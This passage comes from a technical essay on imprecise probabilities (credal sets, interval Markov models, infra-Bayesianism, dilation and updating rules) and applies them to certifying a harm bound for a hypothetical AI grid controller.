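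On this interpretation, an upper probability describes what the engineers are prepared to do, and there need not be a correct probability for it to bound. If they report an upper probability of $10^{-6}$, they commit to insuring £1 million of blackout losses for £1. If they would insist on £10, they don't accept their own bound.

In the *sensitivity* interpretation, one distribution is right, but nobody knows which. The upper probability is an upper bound on the right probability, and the bound can fail if the right distribution lies outside the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes a related idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a black box containing a precise probability that a person can consult only indirectly. Good may have meant this probability as a real part of the person's beliefs or only as a device for calculation.

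The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a credal set can itself be someone's state of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), he distinguished people who have a definite degree of belief but can't work out what it is from people who have no definite degree of belief. He found the second case more interesting and thought it was sometimes the only reasonable response to the evidence. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion, and the person's belief to the opinion of the committee as a whole.

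Levi's rule permits an option only if it has the best expected outcome under at least one probability in the set, and he adds further conditions that depend on the person's values. Suppose a blackout would cost £1 billion and the controller would save £5,000 a year. The expected loss is about £210 a year at the engineers' lower probability and about £10,000 at the upper. Installing the controller is therefore better at the lower probability and worse at the upper, so this part of Levi's rule allows either choice, while a worst-case rule would forbid installation.

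A puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows why the interpretation matters. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Preferring red to blue implies that red is more probable than blue, while the other preference implies the opposite, so no single distribution justifies both. If one distribution were right and merely unknown, these people would be making a mistake whichever it was. Someone with an indefinite belief could reasonably prefer the bets whose odds she knows. (Another explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of being able to manipulate the odds.)

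A regulator will usually want the sensitivity interpretation, because her limit concerns the grid and not the engineers' betting prices. But then she needs a reason to think the right distribution is in the set.

### Computing the maximum

A model of a grid usually advances in small steps, and the uncertainty applies to each step. In a *Markov model*, the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. An *interval Markov model* gives a range for each of these probabilities. Here is a small hypothetical one for the grid, which advances hour by hour:

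| From | To | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Strained | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Strained | Strained | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Strained | Blackout | $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-9}$ |

With the remaining probability, the grid returns to normal or stays there. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability of a blackout within $k$ hours, starting from state $s$. It is 1 if a blackout has already happened, and $V_0$ is 0 for the other states. If $\Gamma_s$ is the set of distributions that the ranges allow from state $s$, then

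$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{p \in \Gamma_s} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_k(s').$$

The algorithm for finding the maximum first gives each possible next state its minimum probability. It then hands out the remaining probability in order from the most to the least dangerous state, filling each up to its upper limit before moving to the next.

With one hour left, the highest probability of a blackout from the strained state is $10^{-9}$. With two hours left, it is $10^{-9} + 0.5 \times 10^{-9} = 1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ from the strained state and $0.03 \times 10^{-9} = 3 \times 10^{-11}$ from the normal state. With three hours left, it is

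$$0.03 \times 1.5 \times 10^{-9} + 0.97 \times 3 \times 10^{-11} \approx 7.4 \times 10^{-11}$$

from the normal state. Repeating the step 8,760 times gives an upper probability of about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for a year, half the regulator's limit. The lower probability is about $10^{-8}$.

If the controller can choose between actions, the calculation finds the maximum probability of harm for each action and picks the action with the lowest maximum. The model is then an *interval Markov decision process*, and *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents software for solving such models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent called "nature" that sets the probabilities as unfavourably as the model allows.

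### Does the unknown value stay the same?

Suppose harm requires a valve to stick on day one and move on day two. On each day, it sticks with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If this probability has the same value $x$ on both days, the probability of harm is $x(1-x)$, so the upper probability is 0.25, reached at $x = 0.5$. If the probability can change overnight, the upper probability is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, reached when the valve sticks with probability 0.9 on day one and 0.1 on day two.

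A manufacturing fault might give the valve the same sticking probability every day, but temperature, maintenance or an attacker could change it. Engineers who wrongly assume the probability is constant would report a bound less than a third of the correct one. Suilen and colleagues call uncertainty *static* if the probability is assumed to stay constant and *dynamic* if it can change.

The backward calculation gives 0.81 because it takes the worst value separately in each state. Fixing all the transition probabilities in advance would not change the result. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) distinguishes models that keep one set of transition probabilities throughout from models that can use a different set at each step. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves that both kinds give the same bounds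 on the probability of ever reaching a given state. In an interval model of the valve, "day one" and "day two, after sticking" are different states with separate ranges, so their values can be 0.9 and 0.1 even if neither ever changes. To get 0.25, the engineers must also require the two values to be equal.

That requirement violates *rectangularity*, the property that the values possible in one state don't depend on the values in another. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) proves that rectangular sets are the only ones for which the backward method works in general. Engineers who know that two steps share an unknown value can either attempt a harder calculation or ignore the connection and accept a bound that may be too high but is never too low.

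The question makes no difference to the three-state grid, because the highest probabilities of strain and blackout are the worst at every step. It matters when the same value raises the risk at one step and lowers it at another. Intermediate assumptions are possible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a longer introduction to the subject, covers a class of sets called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", which limit how often the probabilities can depart from their normal values.

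*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a programming language in which every unknown probability has a name, so a modeller can state which parts of a model share a value. In one example, a fair coin selects one of two branches. An unknown probability then decides whether the score is 0 or 10 in the first branch, and 0 or −10 in the second. If both branches share the same unknown probability, the gains and losses cancel and the expected score is exactly 0. A fast method that passes ranges through the calculation doesn't track that the probability is shared, and returns a range of −5 to 5.

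The exact method tries both extremes of every unknown, so 20 unknowns require about a million cases. Computing these exact bounds is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so no method is likely to be fast on every model. The compiler also rejects programs that use one name twice in a row, as the valve with a constant value would, because the programmer might mean either that the second outcome copies the first or that it is a new trial with the same probability.

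### Who chooses the edge of the set?

Computing an upper probability requires a set of priors instead of a single prior, and someone has to choose which priors to include. The table shows how the engineers' answer depends on that choice.

| Highest weight allowed for C | Upper probability of harm per year |
|---|---|
| 0 (C left out) | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 0.0001 | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 0.001 | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
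| 0.01 | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.1 | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Towards the bottom of the table, the bound is nearly proportional to the highest weight. The engineers have to defend that maximum, which may be no easier than defending the single weight for C that a Bayesian needs. If they have too little evidence to tell whether the weight is 0.0001 or 0.001, they will probably also be unsure whether the maximum should be 0.001 or 0.01.

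A set that is too wide makes the bound useless, as the contamination classes did before any harm-free operation. If the set allows every distribution, the upper probability is 1. A set that is too narrow leaves out dangerous possibilities such as C. The controller easily meets the limit when C is left out, but if C is true, the harm rate is about 9,000 times the bound. Walley acknowledged in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999) that sets of probability measures, though very general, may not be informative enough for some purposes.

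Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, object to the "sharp boundary" between distributions that count as possible and those that don't. If the boundary is at a weight of 0.01, that weight determines the whole bound, while a weight of 0.0101 has no effect.

Data can help set the boundary of the set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rule that keeps every model under which the data are at least a fraction $\alpha$ as probable as under the best-fitting model. At $\alpha = 1$ only the best-fitting model remains, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 the set grows to include every model. For a harm-free record, the formula behind the rule of three, with $\alpha$ in place of $\delta$, gives the highest harm rate in the set. After three million system-years without harm,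 that rate is $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$ with $\alpha = 0.001$.

Their own method judges plausibility using training cases similar to the one at hand, so the set of probabilities widens when there are few such cases. This is a sensible way to treat an unprecedented controller, but someone still has to choose $\alpha$ and decide which cases count as similar.

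### Elga's argument for sharp probabilities

If a set of probabilities needs a precise boundary, a single precise probability may seem simpler. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) goes further, arguing that perfectly rational people always have precise degrees of belief.

He begins with a case that seems to favour imprecision. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing in this evidence determines how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste, so a range such as 10% to 80% looks reasonable. Now imagine someone who has that range for an event $H$ and cares only about money. She knows that she will get two offers, one immediately after the other:

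- Bet A loses \$10 if $H$ is true and wins \$15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins \$15 if $H$ is true and loses \$10 otherwise.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of \$5, so refusing both is a mistake. Someone with a single probability for $H$ never refuses both, because Bet A is attractive whenever that probability is below 60% and Bet B whenever it is above 40%. For someone with the range of probabilities, each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in the range and a negative one at others, so rules like Levi's allow her to refuse both.

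Elga considers several ways she could avoid this and rejects them all. She could bet using the midpoint of her range, 45%. But then she would value a ticket worth \$100 if $H$ is true at exactly \$45, and her evidence supports that price no better than it supports a precise probability. Her range could narrow when she refuses Bet A, but then her opinion about $H$ would change without new evidence. She could plan to take Bet B if she refuses Bet A, or judge the two choices as a sequence. Elga replies that Bet B has the same consequences for her whether or not anyone has offered her Bet A, so taking it can't be optional in one case and compulsory in the other.

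Levi accepts that a rational person may refuse both, because he sees no obligation to use the same distribution in separate decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler argues that Elga has not established his claims about how sharp and imprecise theories handle such sequences.

The reply most relevant to harm bounds concerns the worst-case rule, which tells people to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga withdrew his claim that this rule allows people to refuse both bets, after other philosophers showed him the mistake. Someone who follows the rule can reason backwards from Bet B. If she has taken Bet A, her worst-case expected loss is \$5, and adding Bet B gives her a certain gain of \$5, so she will take Bet B. If she has refused Bet A, Bet B alone has a worst-case expected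 loss of \$7.50, so she will refuse it too. Taking Bet A therefore leads to a gain of \$5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she takes both. Another drawback of the rule is that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Elga's argument therefore does not rule out limits on an upper probability, but it is a reason not to check actions one at a time. Suppose one switching command strains the grid in hot weather and relieves it in cold weather, and another does the opposite. A guardrail that checks each command separately may reject both, even if issuing them together would be safe in any weather.

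### Weighted and ranked sets

Halpern and Leung keep a set of distributions but give each a weight between 0 and 1, with the most plausible at 1. In their example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake is broken, and if they are fifteen feet high, ten are. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or stop and check. The *regret* of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have:

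| Choice | Regret if one is broken | Regret if ten are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 10,000 | 0 |
| Check | 4,999 | 4,999 |

With equal weights, checking has the lowest maximum regret. Then a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this is 90% if one cupcake is broken and about 35% if ten are, so the weight of the ten-cupcake distribution falls to about 0.39. The weighted regret of continuing is now at most about 3,900, less than the 4,999 for checking, so the robot should continue. A Bayesian would add the weighted regrets, but Halpern and Leung take the largest. Bengio and colleagues choose their cautious hypothesis in a similar way, by maximizing weight times harm.

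Halpern and Leung warn that these weights make sense only if one stable distribution generates all the observations. They would not suit a valve whose probability of sticking changes overnight. Regret also depends on which options are available. If the robot could also continue at double the gains and losses, its maximum regret would be 10,000 for ordinary continuing and 14,999 for checking. Adding an option it would never choose would therefore reverse the order of the other two, and a safety verdict should not change for that reason.

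More seriously, the probability of harm can exceed the largest weighted value. If C had a weight of 0.39, its weighted harm rate would be $3.9 \times 10^{-4}$, but the grid's harm rate would still be $10^{-3}$ if C were true.

Ranking the distributions avoids this. Elga describes a theory by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that gives each distribution a degree of reliability and applies the worst-case rule only to those that are reliable enough. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider drop distributions whose relative likelihood is below a threshold that Halpern and Leung call a "somewhat arbitrary" parameter. A lower threshold gives a wider set.

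The engineers' table of maximum weights for C is a ranking of this kind. Instead of defending one row, they could report that the controller meets the limit as long as C's weight is below about 0.0009. The regulator would still have to make a judgement about C, but she would know that the licence depends on whether she is confident enough that its weight is below that threshold. She could demand a wider margin when more people are at risk.

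### Infra-Bayesianism

An AI system that plans its own actions needs more than a bound on one fixed policy. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. While a Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to every observation, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions, so a hypothesis about the grid could describe the lines in detail and leave the operators' reactions unspecified. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value over the set.

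The members of the set are *affine measures*, or *a-measures*. Each consists of an ordinary probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda \ge 0$ and an offset $b \ge 0$. The worst-case value of a payoff $f$ over the set $\Psi$ is

$$\underline{E}_\Psi[f] = \inf_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\, \in\, \Psi} \left(\lambda E_\mu[f] + b\right).$$

The offset records payoffs from possibilities that observation has ruled out, so that the agent's later choices agree with its original plan. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, and $f$ is 1 when no harm occurs and 0 when it does, the result is 1 minus the upper probability of harm.

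The theory can also combine weighted and unweighted uncertainty. For example, the engineers might give A and B weights of 0.9 and 0.1 but have no weight for C. The weighted pair would then have a harm probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, while C would have a harm probability of $10^{-3}$, and the agent would plan for the higher of the two.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a proof-of-concept agent for simple slot machines. In one experiment, the chance of a payout changed every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm because its chance of a payout never fell below 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had paid better for a long time, because past rounds need not resemble the next. A Bayesian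 with a uniform prior over the possible chances would also have chosen the second arm.

Another experiment had two arms, one that paid 1 with a probability of 0.7 and one that paid 1 with a probability of 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first arm was also a trap, with a small chance of losing 1,000 (about 1% per pull, judging by the reported regrets). The Bayesian agents had a prior over safe and risky worlds, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned them no probabilities. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for that world.

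| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose that arm 99 times. It did so because it plans for a trap, even though the trap is rarely there.

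A 1% prior is an extreme mistake when the true probability is 99%, and a much less mistaken prior would also have made the Bayesian cautious. Based on expected rewards alone, an agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid that arm if it assigned the risky world a probability above about 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to assign that probability, but its designers still had to include the trap in its set. Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds remain linear, so the average loss per round need not shrink with experience.

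Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, a study partly funded by ARIA, ask when an agent can learn such hypotheses efficiently. In their problem, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. In each round, the learner picks an arm and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set under the true hypothesis, which the learner doesn't know. Let $V^*$ be the highest average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The regret after $T$ rounds is

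$$R_T = T V^* - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. For hypotheses defined by linear constraints, with arms and outcomes that lie in balls, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average shortfall after a million rounds would be about 0.001. Their earlier version had a regret of about $T^{2/3}$, or 0.01 per round, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it. No algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

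This guarantee covers average reward and does not bound harm during learning. The algorithm deliberately tries arms that might turn out well, which would be dangerous if some of those arms were commands that cause blackouts.

Small changes to the problem also make it NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for every case is very unlikely to exist. For example, the outcomes can form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a list of outcomes, or the arms can form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. In these cases, finding the arm with the best guarantee is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which this task is easy but learning is hard.

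Checking a given arm is much easier than finding the best one. With linear constraints, the worst case for one arm is a minimum over a convex set, which standard methods find quickly. A regulator who only has to check the engineers' proposed controller can therefore avoid the hardest part of the calculation.

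## When new evidence widens the range

The engineers will keep learning about the grid after the regulator licenses the controller, so they need a way to update a credal set. The usual one is the *generalized Bayes rule*. It conditions every distribution in the set on the evidence $E$ and takes the highest and lowest results:

$$\overline{P}(H \mid E) = \sup_{P \in K} \frac{P(H \cap E)}{P(E)}, \qquad \underline{P}(H \mid E) = \inf_{P \in K} \frac{P(H \cap E)}{P(E)}.$$

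One would expect evidence to narrow the range between these two values, and often it does. But in some cases the engineers can tell before they look that the range will widen whatever they see. Statisticians call this *dilation*. An observation with possible outcomes $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ dilates $H$ if, for every outcome,

$$\underline{P}(H \mid E_i) < \underline{P}(H) \le \overline{P}(H) < \overline{P}(H \mid E_i).$$

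Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* traces the first published account of dilation to I. J. Good in 1974 and the first systematic study to Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman in 1993.

### A fair coin and a fight

Someone tosses a fair coin on the day a champion boxer fights a champion wrestler. You know nothing about who is likely to win, but you are sure the coin and the fight don't affect each other. A witness then tells you that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. How probable is heads now?

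Let $\beta$ be the boxer's probability of winning. The probability of a match is $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever $\beta$ is. So

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\beta/2}{1/2} = \beta.$$

If $\beta$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads. A report that the results differ would give $1-\beta$, which has the same range. Either report therefore widens the probability of heads from exactly one half to the full range from 0 to 1.

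The range widens because the same evidence raises the event's probability under some distributions and lowers it under others. A match makes heads more likely if the boxer is the favourite and less likely if the wrestler is. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that dilation always involves opposite effects like these. For each outcome, the event and the outcome are negatively correlated under any distribution that gives the event its lowest updated probability, and positively correlated under any that gives it the highest.

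That condition is necessary but not sufficient. Pedersen and Wheeler found one that is both, for closed and convex sets. Dilation occurs exactly when, for each outcome, the event and that outcome are negatively correlated under every distribution whose updated probability for the event is close enough to the lowest, and positively correlated under every distribution whose updated probability is close enough to the highest. Dilation is therefore impossible if the event and the evidence are independent under every distribution in the set.

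### A harm bound that doubles

The same thing can happen to a harm bound. Suppose the grid controller can send backup power through either of two lines. One has a faulty breaker, but the engineers have no idea which. Each January the controller chooses a line for the year at random, with equal chances. A blackout occurs only if a surge, which has a probability of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per year, strikes while the controller is using the faulty line. The surge, the choice and the location of the fault are independent.

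Let $\beta$ now be the probability that the fault is on line 1. Before the controller chooses, the probability of a blackout is

$$2 \times 10^{-6} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\beta + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta)\right) = 10^{-6},$$

exactly the regulator's limit. Once the engineers see that the controller has chosen line 1, the probability is $2 \times 10^{-6} \times \beta$, which could be anything from 0 to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. If it has chosen line 2, the range is the same. The controller therefore meets the limit in December and has an upper probability of twice the limit in January, whichever line it chooses.

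A Bayesian who gave each line an equal chance of being faulty would report $10^{-6}$ in both months. But in January the actual harm rate is either 0 or $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

There is a limit to how far a bound can rise. For any distribution $P$ in the set,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \cap E)}{P(E)} \le \frac{P(H)}{P(E)} \le \frac{\overline{P}(H)}{\underline{P}(E)}.$$

The new upper probability is therefore at most the old one divided by the lower probability of the evidence. Each line had a probability of one half, so the bound could at most double, as it did. If every distribution assigns an alarm a probability of at least one in ten per year, the alarm could raise a bound of $10^{-6}$ to at most $10^{-5}$. That bound could become vacuous only if at least one distribution assigned the evidence a probability of about one in a million or less.

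This is less reassuring than it sounds, because any sufficiently detailed observation is improbable. Suppose the controller instead draws one of a million equally likely settings. Exactly one setting is certain to cause a blackout, but we don't know which. Before the draw, the probability of a blackout is $10^{-6}$. Afterwards, the probability that the controller has drawn the bad setting can be anything from 0 to 1. The bound becomes vacuous whichever setting is drawn, even though each had only a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn.

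A single Bayesian distribution can't behave like this, because its updated probabilities average out to the original one. A probability of $10^{-6}$ therefore has at most a one in a thousand chance of rising to $10^{-3}$ or more. The same is true of each distribution in the credal set. If one of them assigns probability 1 to setting 417 being bad, its probability of harm jumps to 1 when the controller draws 417 and falls to 0 otherwise. The upper probability rises on every draw because a different distribution gives the maximum for each setting.

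### Is dilation irrational?

The philosopher Roger White argues that a rational person's beliefs would not dilate, so imprecise degrees of belief are a mistake. *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) summarizes a talk in which he defended the old-fashioned view that someone with no idea whether a proposition is true should give it a probability of one half.

His example is a fair coin with a proposition written on one side and its negation on the other. Somebody who knows which is true has put the true one on the heads side and painted over the heads and tails markings. You toss the coin and it lands with the proposition facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the proposition is true. You must now give heads and the proposition the same probability. But seeing the proposition face up seems to give you no evidence about whether it is true or whether the coin landed heads. If neither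 probability should change, the proposition's must have been one half before the toss.

In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey strengthens the objection with Bas van Fraassen's principle that, roughly, your present opinions must agree with the ones you expect to hold later. Before the toss, you can foresee that your belief about heads will dilate. Topey argues that the principle and the standard account of imprecise belief, as James Joyce defends it, can together lead to inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of imprecision must then either give a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept a precise probability in White's case.

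In a passage that Pedersen and Wheeler quote, Joyce calls a report of a match "highly evidentially relevant" to heads, even for someone entirely ignorant about the other event. The calculation for the boxer supports him, because a match leaves the probability of heads at one half only if $\beta$ is one half, and nobody has any evidence for that value. White can't rely on Lewis's Principal Principle either, because the report bears directly on how the coin landed and is therefore inadmissible.

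The result is also odd with precise probabilities. Someone who is 90% sure that the boxer will win must become 90% sure of heads after learning that the coin lands heads if and only if the boxer wins, although the coin is fair. Hart and Titelbaum (2015), in *Intuitive Dilation?*, therefore attribute the strangeness of White's example to learning an "if and only if" statement, and say that results in such a case were bound to be counterintuitive.

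Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each partly right. With a single distribution, if one event is irrelevant to another, the second is irrelevant to the first. Credal sets lack this symmetry, and Pedersen and Wheeler accuse White of assuming it. But they also reject Joyce's view that the theory forces the belief about the coin to dilate. A modeller who knows that a report is irrelevant to an estimate can choose a set of distributions that reflects this, and they call dilation *improper* when it comes from a set that doesn't. They offer their own model of White's coin to show that credal sets can accommodate both intuitions, but they don't insist that it is the correct model.

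Joyce's reply seems right for the controller. Once it has chosen line 1, the harm rate depends entirely on whether line 1 is faulty. If the engineers declared the choice irrelevant, their calculation would again give $10^{-6}$, but the actual harm rate would still be either 0 or $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

Gong and Meng (2017) point out in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that how much dilation should bother anyone depends on what the range means. If the two ends are buying and selling prices, a wider range just means you decline more bets. If the range is an estimate of some true probability, it is frustrating to know that it will widen. A regulator who reads the upper probability as a bound on the true probability faces this frustration, but she has no reason to think the update is wrong.

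### Should the regulator refuse to look?

Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good showed that someone with a single probability distribution should never expect to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with this result.

Suppose a blackout would cost £1 billion and the controller saves £1,500 a year. In December the expected loss is £1,000, so the utility expects to gain £500 by running the controller. In January the worst-case expected loss is £2,000, so a utility that follows the worst-case rule will switch the controller off and gain nothing. If the utility can foresee this in December, it should be willing to pay up to £500 *not* to learn which line the controller has chosen.

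A Bayesian utility would not pay to avoid seeing which line is chosen. If it is 90% sure that the fault is on line 1, seeing the choice raises its expected gain from £500 to £650, because it will then run the controller only when the choice is line 2.

Some philosophers respond to dilation by being selective about evidence. Pedersen and Wheeler describe how Henry Kyburg avoided it by always using the most precise estimate available, which meant giving up Bayesian conditioning. They also mention Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern's proposal to decide first whether it is worth updating a particular hypothesis on a particular piece of evidence.

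More simply, the utility can choose a whole plan in December and stick to it. The plan "run the controller whichever line it chooses" has an expected gain of £500 for every value of $\beta$, and looking at the new evidence doesn't reduce that gain if the utility keeps to the plan. (The offsets in infra-Bayesianism serve the same purpose.) The drawback is that in January the utility will be running a controller that might have twice the permitted harm rate, and it will have to defend this to the people exposed to the risk.

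Refusing to look would also waste useful information, because engineers who know that line 1 is in use know which breaker to inspect first. Until they can inspect it, they could have the controller alternate between the lines every day. If the surge is equally likely on any day, this makes the harm rate about $10^{-6}$ for the year whichever breaker is faulty, so the bound no longer doubles in January.

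A certificate should therefore state what information its bound is based on. "At most $10^{-6}$ per year, before the controller chooses a line" is correct, but omitting the condition makes it misleading. For foreseeable observations, the certificate can give the updated range or at least the ceiling from the formula above. If the regulator wants the limit of $10^{-6}$ to still hold after any observation that every distribution gives a probability of at least 1%, an initial bound of $10^{-8}$ is enough.

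The certificate should also report the lower probability, because it helps distinguish dilation from evidence that the risk is higher. If an inspection finds the fault on the line in use, both ends of the range become $2 \times 10^{-6}$. If the engineers learn only which line is in use, the upper end rises to that value but the lower end falls to 0. Both findings warrant some response, but only the inspection shows that the controller is over the limit.

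### Dempster's rule and the geometric rule

Other updating rules sometimes give narrower ranges. Arthur Dempster's, from 1967, divides the highest probability of harm together with the evidence by the highest probability of the evidence. The *geometric rule*, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed as an alternative, does the same with the lowest values:

$$\overline{P}_{\text{D}}(H \mid E) = \frac{\sup_P P(H \cap E)}{\sup_P P(E)}, \qquad \underline{P}_{\text{G}}(H \mid E) = \frac{\inf_P P(H \cap E)}{\inf_P P(E)}.$$

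Each rule gets the other end of its range by applying the formula to "no harm" and subtracting from 1.

Gong and Meng compare the rules on an old puzzle. A prison will parole one of three inmates, Adam, Ben or Carl, chosen at random. Adam asks a guard to name one of the other two who will not get parole, and the guard truthfully names Ben. If Adam is the one getting parole, the guard could have named either Ben or Carl, and the probability $\delta$ that he would name Ben is unknown. Given the guard's answer, Adam's chance of parole is $\delta/(1+\delta)$, which is between 0 and one half.

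The other comparison uses a made-up election poll that asks people for their party and their preferred candidate. Of those polled, 40% answer both questions, 20% give only a party, 20% give only a candidate and 20% answer neither. Since 30% name Hillary Clinton and 40% name no candidate, the probability that a voter supports her is between 30% and 70%. The table shows what happens to the range in each example after the guard names someone or the pollsters learn a voter's party. The results are the same whichever name or party it is.

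| Rule | Adam's chance of parole (1/3 before) | Support for Clinton (30% to 70% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 0 to 1/2 | 17% to 83% |
| Dempster | 1/2 | 29% to 71% |
| Geometric | 0 | 33% to 67% |

Whatever the guard replies, Dempster's rule makes Adam more hopeful and the geometric rule makes him despair. Using Dempster's rule amounts to assuming that a guard free to choose would certainly have named whichever prisoner he did name, so the assumption made when he names Ben contradicts the one made when he names Carl.

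Someone who bets this way is certain to lose money. When Adam thinks his probability of parole is one third, he would accept £2.10 for a ticket that pays £6 if he is paroled. After the guard's reply raises that probability to one half, he would buy the ticket back for £2.90. He loses 80p whatever happens. Gong and Meng call this *sure loss* and prove that the generalized Bayes rule never leads to it.

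They also prove that the generalized Bayes range always contains the ranges from Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. For evidence with two possible outcomes, if either rule dilates a probability, the other must narrow it, as in the poll. This theorem applies to credal sets that satisfy a condition called 2-monotonicity.

The two-line example doesn't satisfy that condition, and switching rules would not help anyway. Every distribution gives line 1 the same probability of being chosen, so the denominators are equal and all three formulas give a range of 0 to $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

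The generalized Bayes rule is the better choice for a harm bound. If the right distribution is in the set before the update, its updated version is in the set afterwards, so the upper probability is still a valid bound. A rule that gives a narrower range can leave the right answer out. For example, the geometric rule puts Adam's chance of parole at zero, but his real chance could be one half.

A wide range can also be enough to make a decision. If Adam could swap places with Carl, he should, because his chance is at most one half and Carl's is at least one half.

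### Ranges that always shrink

Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, study constriction, the opposite of dilation, in which the range narrows whatever the new evidence turns out to be. They prove that the generalized Bayes rule can't narrow the range for every outcome if the set of initial probabilities for the event is closed, meaning it includes its end points. The updated probabilities of the distribution with the highest initial probability of harm average out to that initial value, so at least one outcome must leave the top of the range as high as before or raise it.

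If a developer's method is guaranteed to lower the upper probability of harm whatever the test results, it does something other than condition on those results. Caprio and Seidenfeld list several possibilities. The analysts may have selected one distribution from the set, such as the one with maximum entropy. They may have used another updating rule, or deliberately forgotten an observation that had caused dilation, which restores the earlier, narrower range.

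They may also have pooled their opinions. In Morris DeGroot's model, each member of a group repeatedly replaces their own distribution with a weighted average of everyone's until they all agree. Suppose one grid engineer gives hypothesis C a weight of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.01. If they settle on the midpoint, the upper probability of harm falls from $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ to about $5.2 \times 10^{-6}$, although neither has learned anything about the grid. Pooling may be a sensible way to reach a decision, but the regulator should not count it as evidence of safety.

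### Belief inertia

Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed in *Divisive conditioning* (1997) that dilation persists in some robust Bayesian models even as the data grow without limit. A credal set can also be so wide that no amount of evidence narrows it, which philosophers call *belief inertia*.

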